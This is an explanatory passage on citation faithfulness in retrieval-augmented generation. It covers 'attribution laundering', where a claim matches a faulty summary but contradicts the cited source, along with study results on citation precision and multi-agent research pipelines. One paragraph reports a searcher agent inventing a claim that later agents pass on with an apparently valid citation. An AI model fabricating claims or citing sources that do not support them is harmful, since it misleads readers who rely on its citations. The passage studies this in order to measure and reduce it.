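Annotators can catch missing caveats if they see the full source instead of one passage. Reading the full source takes much longer, and annotators would have to read every source when a conclusion draws on several, but they would not need any information about how the model works.

### A claim that matches a faulty summary

Many systems summarize their sources before writing an answer. Suppose a company's report shows that sales grew by 3% after falling by 9% the year before, but the summary gives the growth as 9%. The model reads the summary, writes "Sales grew by 9%" and cites the report. A judge that compares the claim with the summary will find full support. The model also relied on the summary, so the claim is faithful to the summary in both senses, but the cited report contradicts the claim.

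Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, calls this attribution laundering, and measured how much citation scores depend on the text used for checking. One model answered 944 questions from full documents or from shortened versions of them. An entailment model then scored the citations against the text the model had read and against the original sources:

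| What the model read | Citation precision against that text | Citation precision against the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Full documents | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Sentences copied from the documents | 0.49 | 0.48 to 0.49 |
| Documents with less important words deleted | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| A generated summary | 0.86 | 0.12 |

A developer who checked citations only against the text the model read would choose the summarizer by a wide margin. The contrast is similar for claims, with 17% unsupported by the summaries and 88% by the originals.

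But much of the drop probably comes from the checking method. The summaries did not record which source each part came from, so Mody's software had to search for a source snippet that supported each part. On average it found one for only 41% of them, and a citation with no match got no credit. This method is harsh. The text in the row for deleted words contains only words from the originals, yet it scores even lower than the summaries. Mody points out that a failed search does not mean the source lacks the evidence, and no people checked the results. The 0.12 is therefore weak evidence of how often the summaries were wrong, but the gap does show that a high score against a summary can't replace a check against the source.

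Research agents can add several such steps. Hirsch and colleagues studied systems in which one agent searches, another writes notes from the results, and a third, the orchestrator, writes the report. They checked each agent's sentences against what that agent had received, and found chains in which the searcher invented a claim and the other two passed it on accurately. The later agents passed this test even though the final claim had no source.

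The risk was much greater when an agent combined several documents. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the snippets copied from single documents had problems, compared with 62% of the sentences in summaries of several search results and 71% of those in the researcher's notes. The last two figures include missing or incomplete citations as well as invented content. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the notes, the share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. With only 50 questions, the small gain in adequately cited sentences could be due to chance.
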